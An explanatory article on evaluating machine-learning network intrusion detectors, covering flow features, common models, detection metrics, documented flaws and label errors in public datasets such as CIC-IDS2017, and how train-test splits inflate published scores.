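# Testing machine-learning network intrusion detectors against evasion, wrong labels and poisoned training data

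## How a learned intrusion detector works and where it can fail

A network intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack, such as a scan for open services, a run of guessed passwords, or a flood of requests meant to knock a server offline. The system usually works on a copy of the traffic that a router or switch forwards to it, and a human analyst decides what to do about the alerts. Some products also block suspicious traffic automatically. Many systems use rules that people write by hand, but a learned detector uses a statistical model that its builders fit to examples of past traffic.

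### Signatures and learned models

Practitioners call a hand-written rule a signature. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) describes how signatures work in Suricata, an open-source program that it calls the de facto standard. A rule first names a protocol and a direction of traffic, then the text or bytes to look for and where to look. In one example, web servers expose their configuration through a standard diagnostic page. A good rule looks for the page's title in the server's reply. A weaker rule looks for the page's usual file name in the visitor's request, so it misses a renamed page and fires when someone requests a page that isn't there.

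Whoever writes a signature must decide how closely it should match the known attack. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024) explains, from a vendor's perspective, that a tight signature misses small variants of the attack and a loose one raises alarms on legitimate traffic. It adds that often only tight signatures are deployed, for fear of false alarms.

The builders of a learned detector collect traffic, label each piece as benign or as an attack, and let an algorithm find the combination of measurements that separates the two. They hope the detector will also catch attacks for which nobody has written a signature. Flood (2025) observes in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, that researchers often give this goal as their motivation but rarely measure whether their detectors achieve it. Hand-written rules have a similar weakness. Teuwen and colleagues had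 60 people write 3,146 valid rules and found that the participants struggled to write rules that worked beyond the test traffic they could see.

### One connection, from packets to alert

Suppose a machine on the internet connects to a company's server and tries a few passwords on its remote-login service. The numbers in this example are invented.

The two machines exchange 26 packets. Each packet has a header with addresses and other delivery information, and most also carry a payload, the content being sent. Remote login encrypts its payloads, so the detector cannot read the guesses.

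A program called a flow exporter groups packets that share the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. Each group is called a flow, and the exporter writes one summary record for it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, lists the fields that most exporters provide: start time, duration, addresses, ports, protocol, type of service, packet count, byte count and TCP control flags. Some exporters compute far more. CICFlowMeter, which was used to create several popular datasets, produces about 80 features.

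From the flow record the detector takes the numbers that its model expects:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration in seconds | 2.4 |
| Packets from client | 14 |
| Packets from server | 12 |
| Bytes from client | 2,310 |
| Bytes from server | 2,890 |
| Mean size of a client packet, in bytes | 165 |
| Packets per second, both directions | 10.8 |

The model receives only the list (2.4, 14, 12, 2310, 2890, 165, 10.8), called the feature vector. This detector leaves out the addresses because a model could otherwise memorise which machine carried out the attacks in the training data.

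The model turns the vector into a score, here 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the alert threshold at 0.80, so the detector raises an alert. With a threshold of 0.95, the same flow would not have triggered one. The threshold in use is the detector's operating point, and operators usually choose it to keep false alarms at a level their analysts can handle.

A detector that works from flow records cannot use any information those records leave out. Flood gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into the input of a web application. The final exploit is often a single crafted packet or a short series of queries, and the evidence is in the payload, which flow features hardly reflect. Reading payloads is difficult, however, because so much traffic is encrypted. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), an open-source detector, avoids this problem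 by using 28 features per flow and no payload data.

### The common models

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the feature vector, such as whether the mean client packet is smaller than 200 bytes or whether there are more than eight packets per second. Each path through the tests ends in a classification, and the training algorithm picks the tests that best separate the labelled attacks from the labelled benign flows.

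A random forest consists of many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the training flows and of the features. The score can be the share of trees that vote "attack", so 91 votes from 100 trees give 0.91. Boosting instead builds trees one after another. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. XGBoost is a widely used implementation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) re-tested published results and focused on random forests and XGBoost because both had performed well in earlier intrusion-detection studies and on tabular data generally.

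A neural network passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels.

All of these models need labelled attacks, but an anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic does not. In Flood's description, benign traffic follows a probability distribution B, and the training algorithm builds an approximation of it, B̂. The detector flags a feature vector x when B̂(x) < ε, that is, when the model estimates that x is very unlikely in normal use. This works only if attack traffic, with its own distribution M, looks different, so the overlap between the two distributions, ∫ min(B(x), M(x)) dx, has to be close to 0. (It would be 1 if attacks and normal use were statistically identical.) No choice of ε will cleanly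 separate attacks that resemble normal use, because they fall in this overlap.

Many anomaly detectors score flows without estimating a probability directly. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the feature vector into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on benign flows, it rebuilds similar flows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. Kitsune, a well-known research detector, combines several such autoencoders.

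Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that anomaly detection can catch unknown attacks if they change behaviour detectably, but generally produces more false positives than signatures do. A new application or an unusual backup can cause a false alarm because it is also unfamiliar to the detector.

### Measuring a detector

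In another invented example, a test set contains 10,000 flows, 1,000 of which are attacks. At its operating point, the detector flags 950 of the attacks and 90 of the 9,000 benign flows.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | Share of attack flows that the detector flags | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign flows that the detector flags | 90 / 9,000 = 1% |
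| Precision | Share of flagged flows that are attacks | 950 / 1,040 = 91.3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.931 |

F1 is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. It ignores the benign flows that the detector correctly leaves alone.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.6% here, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 90%. Cisco reports 99.99% accuracy for SnortML, its learned detector of web exploits, on about 9.8 million web queries, most of them benign. The same row of results contains 220 true alerts and 243 false ones, a precision of 47.5%, so more than half the alerts an analyst would see are false. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic as well as on the detector.

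AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most of the curve covers false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a published AUROC alone does not show how well a detector works at that rate. For data with few attacks, Campos prefers the area under the precision-recall curve.

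These totals don't show which types of attack got through. The 50 missed flows in the example could be spread across all the attack types, or they could be every SQL injection in the test.

### Where it can fail

The path from traffic to alert, together with the training that comes before it, has two places where the failures examined here can enter:

- **Training:** past traffic and labels *(label noise, poisoning)* → fitted model
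- **Use:** attacker's machine *(evasion)* → packets → flow record → feature vector → model score → threshold → alert

Evasion happens after training. Suppose the password guesser starts to pause between attempts. The flow now lasts 40 seconds instead of 2.4, the rate falls from 10.8 packets per second to 0.65, and the model returns a score of 0.35. This score triggers no alert, although the guesses still reach the server and neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Many research papers produce this effect by editing the feature vector directly, but a real attacker can normally act only on machines they control.

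Label noise is accidental, and it changes the model itself. For example, the people who prepared the training data might have labeled everything the attacking machine sent during one hour as an attack, including its harmless housekeeping traffic. They might also have missed a second attacking machine, so its guesses went into the training set as benign. The training algorithm cannot detect either mistake and fits the model to both. An anomaly detector has a similar problem, since its supposedly clean traffic may contain attacks that nobody noticed.

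Poisoning is deliberate tampering with the training data or the labels. An attacker might send traffic that the detector's owner later collects as an example of normal use, or might gain access to the labels and change them. The attacker may want to make the detector worse in general, or to plant a backdoor so that it performs well on ordinary tests and misses an attack only when the traffic carries a pattern the attacker has chosen.

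A wrong label looks the same whether it is accidental or planted. But accidental errors cluster where the labelling method is weak, whereas an attacker can pick the examples that do the most damage. A test with randomly flipped labels therefore cannot show that a detector resists poisoning, even if the same share of labels is wrong.

### Labels and public datasets

Goldschmidt and Chudá explain why network traffic is harder to label than everyday photographs. Even experts struggle to verify whether a flow is malicious, and different detection tools give contradictory answers. Behaviour that is normal in one network may be an anomaly in another. An infected machine also sends some legitimate traffic, so labelling traffic by the machine that sent it is unreliable. An organisation that labels its own traffic can seldom publish it, because the recordings contain addresses and private content.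 Anonymisation helps, but it removes information that some detectors need.

Researchers therefore stage the traffic. They build a small network, run scripts that imitate office users, launch known attacks at known times, and label the flows by time and address. The literature often calls the result synthetic data. Goldschmidt and Chudá call it emulated, and keep "synthetic" for records that an algorithm generates without any network. Four of these datasets come up again and again, all with known flaws:

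| Dataset | Origin | Size | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset, from a simulated US Air Force network recorded in 1998 | About 148,500 records | 32 |
| UNSW-NB15 | University of New South Wales, 2015, with a commercial traffic generator | 2.54 million flows | 9 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, five working days on a small test network | 3.1 million flows | 14 |
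| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | A similar scenario a year later, on hundreds of virtual machines in Amazon's cloud | 16.2 million flows | 14 |

Published scores on these datasets are very high. Campos lists several papers that report over 99% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017, and one that reports 100% for a single decision tree on UNSW-NB15.

### Use in practice

There is little public evidence about deployed detectors, and researchers disagree about how widely machine learning is used in practice. Flood (2025) wrote that commercial applications are rare, while Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, wrote that machine learning is common in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems. They probably disagree partly because they count different things. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 practitioners used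 AI or machine-learning tools (36% as a defined part of the workflow and 43% informally). The question covered AI of every kind, including an analyst asking a chatbot about an alert, so the result doesn't show how many centres run a learned model on network traffic.

The US Department of Homeland Security (2024) lists network anomaly detection at its cybersecurity agency, CISA, as a current use of AI. The best-documented commercial example is SnortML. *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine* (Stultz, 2024) announced it as an addition to Snort, a well-known signature program. SnortML is a neural network that reads the content of web requests, estimates the probability of an exploit, and runs alongside the signatures. It first covered SQL injection, and Cisco has since added two other kinds of web attack. According to Cisco's *SnortML* documentation, the detector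 is on by default in the "Maximum Detection" policy but may have to be enabled in others. Because SnortML reads payloads, results for flow-based detectors do not directly apply to it.

In Cisco's tests, SnortML caught 539 of 540 attack queries. The model is meant to catch attacks that have no signature, but Snort already had signatures for all of these, so the test gives little idea of how well the model does that. Other vendors disclose less. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes models it trained on real exploits and benign traffic. *ML Defender* lists three companies that publish neither the model design nor the training data for their endpoint security products, which run on individual computers.

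*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) tested a random forest alongside Suricata, which detects attacks using signatures. The random forest scored well on its benchmark but raised almost no alerts in a laboratory network, where Suricata did most of the useful detection. One labelled recording and five live sessions are too little evidence to rank the two approaches, but they show that a model with a strong benchmark score can perform poorly on a different network.

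## Checking the benchmark data and its labels

A near-perfect score on a public dataset can come from a good detector, from attack traffic so uniform that almost any model could pick it out, or from labels that are wrong in the same way in the training and test data. Because you can't tell which from the score alone, anyone testing a detector has to examine the data first, and anyone judging a published claim should check whether the researchers did.

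### An audit before the first test

The most direct way to check the labels is to take flows from each class, find their packets in the original recording, and see whether the traffic matches the label. As Goldschmidt and Chudá point out, outsiders cannot validate a dataset that contains only computed features, so the packet recordings matter even to someone who will train on flow records.

The rarer the labelling errors, the more flows an auditor needs to trace. If 10% of a class is mislabelled, a random sample of 30 flows has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled flow (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26%. Random samples also consist mostly of the most common behaviour, so an auditor may trace 30 copies of the same exchange and never see the unusual ones.

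Flood avoids this problem by grouping the flows first. Flows usually record the same action if they share a destination port and have nearly the same number of bytes in each direction. Grouping on these values reduces tens of thousands of flows to a few clusters, and the auditor then traces one flow from each. A class labelled "password guessing" might turn out to contain one cluster of real guesses, one of connections that the server refused, and one of routine lookups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. The auditor then has to decide whether the refused connections and the lookups belong in the class.

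Duplicates also need attention, because a model can score well on a test flow by memorising its copy in the training data. Some duplicates are accidental. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *CNS2022 Code*, tell users of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to delete a recording that sits in the wrong day's folder and produces each of its flows twice. It is best to remove such copies before computing features, since repeated packets also distort packet counts and timing. Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. A real flood consists of thousands of almost identical flows, so deleting them would misrepresent it. The tester instead has to control how they are split between the training and test data.

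The remaining check is for single features that separate the classes. For each attack class C, Flood trains a random forest on one feature at a time to tell C from benign traffic, and records the highest F1 score, maxᵢ F1(Fᵢ), where Fᵢ is the i-th feature. Some attacks do stand out on one measurement, so a value near 1 is suspicious only when nobody can connect the feature to the way the attack works.

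One example is the initial window size, a setting that a computer sends when it opens a connection. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a model can use this number alone to identify floods made with a tool called Hulk almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 contains the same kind of attack, but a model using the same feature identifies no Hulk flows there. The window size evidently reflects how somebody set up the machines, so a detector that relies on it has learned little about floods.

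### Six flaws

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, sorted the problems they found into six flaws. They call them "smells", a programmers' word for signs of questionable design, because a flaw may be harmless for one use of a dataset and ruinous for another. Flood's thesis gives the fuller account, with a rough automatic measure for each:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Automatic warning sign |
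|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | The attack repeats nearly the same exchange | High average similarity between flows in a cluster |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack separates the classes | High F1 from one feature alone |
| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic carries an attack label for no stated reason | Many attack flows go to ports that background services use |
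| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what the packets do | Most of a flow's four nearest neighbours have a different label |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails and leaves near-identical remnants | Most pairs of flows in a cluster are almost the same |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical actions look different | Unusually many retransmitted packets |

The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 clearly lack diversity. They all request the same page, the Apache web server's default page, under fixed network conditions. In 97% of these attack flows, the server's replies total within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow has that value, so a model can classify all of that 97% correctly by learning the size of one page.

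UNSW-NB15 has highly dependent features. A packet's "time to live" and its protocol together separate attack flows from benign ones with 98% accuracy, although neither has much to do with the attacks. Time to live is a counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross, and operating systems start it at different values. The attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic, so the counter helps separate the two kinds of traffic.

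Labels can be unclear without being wrong. ToN_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, contains a denial-of-service class in which 55% of the working flows are DNS requests. The attacking machine did send them, but they play no part in the attack. In the Infiltration class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the labels are plainly wrong because they mark entire stages of the attack as benign.

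Traffic collapse often starts with a configuration mistake. The password-guessing attack on the file server in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 targeted a closed port, so the server refused every connection and the flows contain no guesses. A detector that finds these flows has only learned to recognise a refused connection, though an operator may well want to know about failed attacks.

Artificial diversity, by contrast, lowers a model's score. Computers resend lost packets, and these resent packets rarely exceed 3% of normal traffic. The rate is above 15% in CIC-IDS2017 and above 34% in Bot-IoT, another dataset of device traffic. The resulting oddities stop a model from reaching 100%. Flood thinks this misleads researchers, because a perfect score would have made them suspect that the problem was trivial, while 99.7% suggests that it is hard enough to need a complex model.

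### How common the flaws are

Flood examined more than 65 attack classes by hand, in seven datasets, and found questionable design in every dataset. Besides those already mentioned, the seven include ISCX 2012, an older dataset from the makers of CIC-IDS2017, and CTU-13, which records the traffic of infected computers. The automatic measures suggest how widespread two of the problems are:

| Dataset | Classes measured | One feature gives F1 of 0.95 or more | At least 95% of pairs in one cluster are near-identical |
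|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| ToN_IoT | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Bot-IoT | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| ISCX 2012 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 38 | 31 |

So for more than half of these classes, a model given one number per flow does about as well as the detectors in many published papers. Nearly all of the traffic in Bot-IoT is repetitive flooding, despite its zero. The retransmissions may keep the measure from picking up the repetition.

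The similarity measures call for some caution. They use the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), and count a pair as near-identical above 0.95. Because Flood scales the features to between 0 and 1, even unrelated flows tend to point in roughly the same direction. On ordinary anomaly-detection datasets from medicine, image recognition and other fields, the average similarity within clusters ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, which overlaps heavily with the intrusion datasets. However, Flood found that the measures, taken together, raised a warning about three times as often on the intrusion datasets as on the others.

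The neighbour test for wrong labels flags a high proportion of flows in a few classes: 81% of the Infiltration flows in CIC-IDS2017, 65% of those in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and 57% of the Shellcode flows in UNSW-NB15. These are not confirmed error rates, because a correctly labelled attack that resembles benign traffic would also fail the test. From manual analysis, Flood attributes most of the overlap to mislabelled or harmless traffic. In one class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, though, the test flags 56% of the flows because they resemble those of another attack.

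The port test is also rough. It flags 98% of UNSW-NB15's Generic class. The documentation describes this class as attacks on encryption, but it consists mostly of DNS records. Flood reports a false-positive rate of about 20% for the test on CTU-13, where some of the malicious traffic does use DNS. A high value is therefore only a reason to inspect the packets.

Researchers rarely seem to check these datasets before using them. Flood and Engelen reviewed 38 papers that used them, published between 2015 and 2023, mostly at leading security conferences. They judged that in 33 papers the researchers assumed the labels were correct and clear, and that in 28 they assumed no single feature gave away the answer. Only three papers showed any sign that the researchers had inspected raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. Flood and Engelen had to infer most of this from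 the methods, since few papers discuss their data at all. Some teams may have checked their data without reporting it.

### Four published results under re-examination

A flawed dataset doesn't automatically invalidate a result, so Flood and colleagues tested whether the conclusions of papers on four prominent methods depended on the flaws. All four papers' conclusions did to some degree. Flood describes these as high-quality papers found early in the review, and as the only four examined in detail. Four is too few to estimate how many other papers have the same problem.

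LUCID is a neural network for detecting denial-of-service floods. It takes ten features from each of the first ten packets of a flow, 100 values in all, on the theory that packet-level detail helps. Flood compared it with a random forest that used only three values from the same packets: total packet size, total TCP size (TCP is the protocol that carries web traffic) and duration. On CIC-IDS2017, both models had an accuracy and an F1 of 0.997. Most of the remaining errors involved connections that had never opened properly, and once Flood removed these, the random forest made no mistakes. LUCID might still do better on more varied attacks, but this test gives no evidence of that because every attack in it targets the same page.

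The method called CADE should recognise traffic unlike anything in its training data. Its developers trained it on benign traffic and two attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested it on a third attack. They left the timestamp among the features, although each attack in that dataset took place within a short period, so the time of day nearly gives the answer. Flood and Engelen repeated the test with and without timestamps, on the original data and on a repaired version. The F1 scores were:

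| Held-out attack | Original, with timestamps | Original, without | Repaired, with timestamps | Repaired, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-login password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk flood | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Flood writes that performance was severely degraded in every setup except the original. That is true for password guessing, where the score falls from 0.87 to 0.12 without timestamps and to zero on the repaired data. But for the other two attacks, CADE does almost perfectly on the repaired data even without timestamps. The experiment shows that the published scores were unstable and that the timestamp inflated at least one of them, but not that CADE relies on timestamps alone.

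Singla and colleagues developed a domain-adaptation method meant to let a detector learn a new type of attack from very few examples by drawing on what it has already learned about others. They tested it on UNSW-NB15 with 100 examples from the new class. In Flood's reproduction, the method reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network. But many flows in the supposedly new class also appeared, almost unchanged, in the classes the detector had already learned. After Flood removed the overlapping flows and the features that revealed the label, the method's advantage shrank from 6 percentage points to 1.5. An ordinary network trained for longer then did slightly better than the new method (84.4% against 83.5%). The clean-up removed so much data that Flood could repeat only one of the three published comparisons.

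AJSMA is an evasion method. It uses the inner workings of a neural network to find small changes to a flow's features that make the network call an attack benign, while keeping the features within certain rules of validity. Flood wrote a much cruder method that needs no access to the model. It changes every attack flow in UNSW-NB15 to a different protocol and gives it the time-to-live values of benign traffic, which AJSMA's rules allow. The attack success rates were:

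| Target | AJSMA | Crude change |
|---|---|---|
| The network AJSMA used to design the changes | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79.0% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 16.6% | 100% |

The comparison is not exact, because Flood's method has no equivalent of AJSMA's step of designing the changes on one model and trying them on another. It still rules out UNSW-NB15 as a way to rank evasion methods, because no method can score higher than a crude one that already succeeds every time. The crude method's perfect score doesn't make it a serious threat, since it alters features that reflect the test network and wouldn't help an attacker on another network.

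### How CIC-IDS2017 came to contain wrong flows and labels

The best-studied errors are in CIC-IDS2017. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the dataset's packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the exporter used to build it, and found two main causes of the errors.

One is the way CICFlowMeter cut traffic into flows. When a computer has nothing more to send over a TCP connection, it sends a packet with a FIN flag. The other side may still have data to send, so the connection closes only after both have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The last few packets, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, then became a separate flow with the same label. A single password guess could produce two attack flows, one of them a two-packet remnant that contains no information about password guessing. These remnants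 make up 25.9% of the dataset.

The remnants also caused wrong labels. In some cases, a remnant led CICFlowMeter to swap the source and destination of the next flow. The dataset's makers labelled flows as attacks if they went from an attacker's address to a victim's during a set period, so an attack flow recorded in the wrong direction could be labelled benign.

The other cause is the labelling rule itself, which labels flows without checking what they contain. Engelen and colleagues found many "attack" flows in which the attacker had sent no data, including most of those labelled as password guessing against a website. In the botnet class, the server meant to control the infected computers had rejected about two-thirds of their connections. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the packets and moved the empty ones into new classes marked "Attempted". They rebuilt or relabelled more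 than 20% of the original records.

They then trained a random forest on each version, counting the attempted attacks as benign. Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after. The changes appear only in individual classes:

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Website password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
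| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Slow HTTP attack | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The botnet result shows that, in the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by the packets that signal a rejected connection, so it was detecting failed connections rather than botnet activity itself. The figures for SQL injection and cross-site scripting mean little, because each test set is only a quarter of 12 or 27 flows.

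Part of the improvement may also come from the new rule, which labels a flow as an attack or not according to whether the attacker sent any data. The amount of data is one of the model's input features, so the rule is easy to learn whether or not it is the right one. Someone who wants alerts for failed attacks might prefer to keep the attempted flows labeled as attacks, or to leave them out of the test.

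Two later teams found more errors. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reported many previously undocumented errors in how the makers of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had run the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. The makers had never released their labelling procedure, so Liu's team reconstructed it, corrected it and published the result. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) reported packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks.

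*Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) reports that between 3.6% and 6.1% of the packets recorded each day from Tuesday to Friday were duplicates. It also reports a port scan of about 64,000 flows in Thursday's traffic, which neither the original dataset nor the 2021 repair labelled as a port scan. The original dataset labels only 2,216 of that day's flows as attacks.

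### Similar scores on flawed and repaired data

Pekar and Jozsa tested whether these errors make a detector perform noticeably worse. They trained random forests on five versions of CIC-IDS2017: the original, the repairs by Engelen's and Lanvin's teams, and two they built themselves with another exporter, NFStream. The forests achieved high accuracy on all five. Detection rates for Thursday's traffic were lower on three versions, including the original, but Pekar and Jozsa could not confirm the large improvements that the two earlier teams had reported.

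One explanation is that they scored each forest against labels from the same version it had learned from. If an error follows a consistent pattern, the forest learns the pattern and scores well by repeating it. For example, in the version by Lanvin's team, Thursday's data contains 64,185 port-scan flows and 291,211 benign ones. A detector that flags every scan flow and no benign ones would have a false-positive rate of 64,185 / 355,396, or 18%, if it were scored against labels that call the scan benign, and a detector that had learned to ignore the scan would score better.

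Similar scores therefore show that a random forest can learn each version's labels about equally well. To find out whether the errors do any harm, a tester needs to train on the flawed labels and score the result against corrected ones. Pekar and Jozsa also warn that high performance can hide flaws in the data. They tried simpler models too, and found that the scores of naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent, varied much more between versions. Running a weak model alongside a strong one is thus an easy way to notice that the data has changed.

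Their study weakens the case against the way CICFlowMeter builds flows. Pekar and Jozsa say that commercial exporters typically end a flow at the first FIN too, so a detector in real use may receive the same kind of remnants. They saw no noticeable overall difference in performance between their own two versions, only one of which ends flows this way. They also found that the repaired CICFlowMeter sometimes keeps adding packets to a flow that should have ended, and a few records contain more than 100 FIN or reset flags. The best way to build flows for a test is probably the way the detector's own exporter will build them. That choice doesn't correct wrong labels, such as a port scan labelled as benign.

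### Choosing a dataset and a version

Goldschmidt and Chudá decline to recommend particular datasets, partly because the field has no agreed measure of quality. They advise starting with the purpose of the test, such as detecting floods on a large network, and looking for a dataset whose attacks and type of network suit it. They prefer recent traffic because both attacks and normal use change. Popular datasets are useful for comparison with earlier work, but they tend to be old, so it helps to add a newer one. They also advise reading the documentation closely without relying on it, because they found wrong entries and timestamps even in decently documented datasets.

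Goldschmidt and Chudá found that 29% of recent papers from leading security conferences used CIC-IDS2017, more than any other public dataset, and that most of these used the original version, which has known errors. The version matters as much as the name, because two papers can both report results "on CIC-IDS2017" when their flows and labels differ substantially. For its claims to be credible, a paper should name the version, explain how the labels were produced, and give the number of flows and a score for each class. Without the class scores, a reader would see no change between the first two versions of CIC-IDS2017.

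A newer dataset isn't necessarily cleaner. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page introduces that dataset by criticising eleven earlier ones, most of which it calls out of date and unreliable. More recently, Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) audited DARPA OpTC, which looks attractive because it covers a large computer system over a long period, includes sophisticated attacks, and combines network traffic with records from the machines themselves. They found errors, imprecise official labels and too little documentation, so it is unclear how well the detectors tested on it perform.

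## Testing on ordinary traffic

Once the data and labels are reasonably sound, a tester can measure how well the detector performs on ordinary traffic, meaning normal use plus attacks that nobody has altered to avoid detection. The score estimates the detector's performance on traffic similar to the test flows. Whether it applies to a working network depends largely on which flows the tester holds back from training and how common attacks are among them.

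### Choosing which flows to hold back

The usual method is to shuffle all the flows, train on 70% or 80% of them and test on the rest. This is not a fair test, because flows are not independent. A password-guessing tool, for example, can produce thousands of almost identical flows within an hour. A 70/30 shuffle puts about 70% of them in the training data, so nearly every test flow has close copies there. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (Friji, Olivereau and Sarkiss, 2023) describes another way for test data to leak into training, which is that the exporter can cut one connection into several flows. If a connection yields two flows and one is in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being in the training set.

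The alternatives keep related flows together or put more distance between training and test:

| Split | What it does | What can still leak | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffles individual flows | Pieces of the same connection, copies from the same attack | Almost nothing |
| By session | Keeps all flows of one exchange together | Other sessions of the same attack | Very little |
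| By campaign | Keeps one whole run of an attack together | Quirks of the shared test network | The run, and often the attack tool |
| By time | Trains on earlier traffic, tests on later traffic | An attack that runs across the cut, quirks of the network | Normal use, and often the attack types |
| Another network | Trains on one network, tests on another | Quirks of shared tools or a shared exporter | Machines, users, layout and mix of traffic |

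Splitting the data by session handles connections that the exporter has cut into pieces, but it does little about repetition, because 10,000 password guesses can be 10,000 separate sessions.

A split by time is closest to real use, since a deployed detector always learns from the past. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls it "temporal snooping" when a test ignores the order of events, and cites several malware-detection studies in which mixing old and new samples inflated the scores. The popular traffic datasets are poorly suited to measuring this effect. The makers of CIC-IDS2017, for example, ran all the denial-of-service tools on one day. A detector trained on the days before has never seen those attacks, so a low score might come from their unfamiliarity and not from any change in the network. Measuring that change, known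 as concept drift, requires a much longer recording of one network, with the same kinds of attack at different times.

Information from the test data can also leak into the detector's development when the training and test sets are cleanly split. Arp and colleagues warn against computing preprocessing statistics over the whole dataset, choosing features by their effect on the test score, and setting the alert threshold on the test data. A tester should set the threshold on a separate validation set. Arp and colleagues also say that flows with doubtful labels must stay in the test data, because removing them makes the test unrealistically easy.

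D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues show how little a random split can test in *Castles Built on Sand* (2023). They trained on 20% of the data and tested on 80%, the reverse of the usual proportions, and scores hardly fell. On datasets with millions of flows, 1% or even 0.1% was enough for training. Their model was also very simple, making one comparison per feature and averaging the results. It had a detection rate of 93.6% and a precision of 97.9% on the password-guessing attacks in a combined collection of Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity datasets.

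### Holding out whole attacks

Campos first reproduced the near-perfect scores with random splits, then held out one attack campaign at a time. The datasets don't mark campaigns, so the boundaries between days partly stood in for them. The best results for telling attacks from benign traffic were:

| Dataset and split | Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random 70/30 | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
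| CIC-IDS2017, by campaign | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| CIC-IDS2017 as corrected by Liu's team, by campaign | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, by campaign | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

Campos attributes the drop from 0.997 to 0.596 to leakage in the random split, but the campaign tests also used shallower trees and fewer benign training flows. Each denial-of-service tool also counted as its own campaign, so the detector was sometimes tested on a tool absent from its training data. That is a reasonable test, but it is harder than detecting a second run of a familiar attack.

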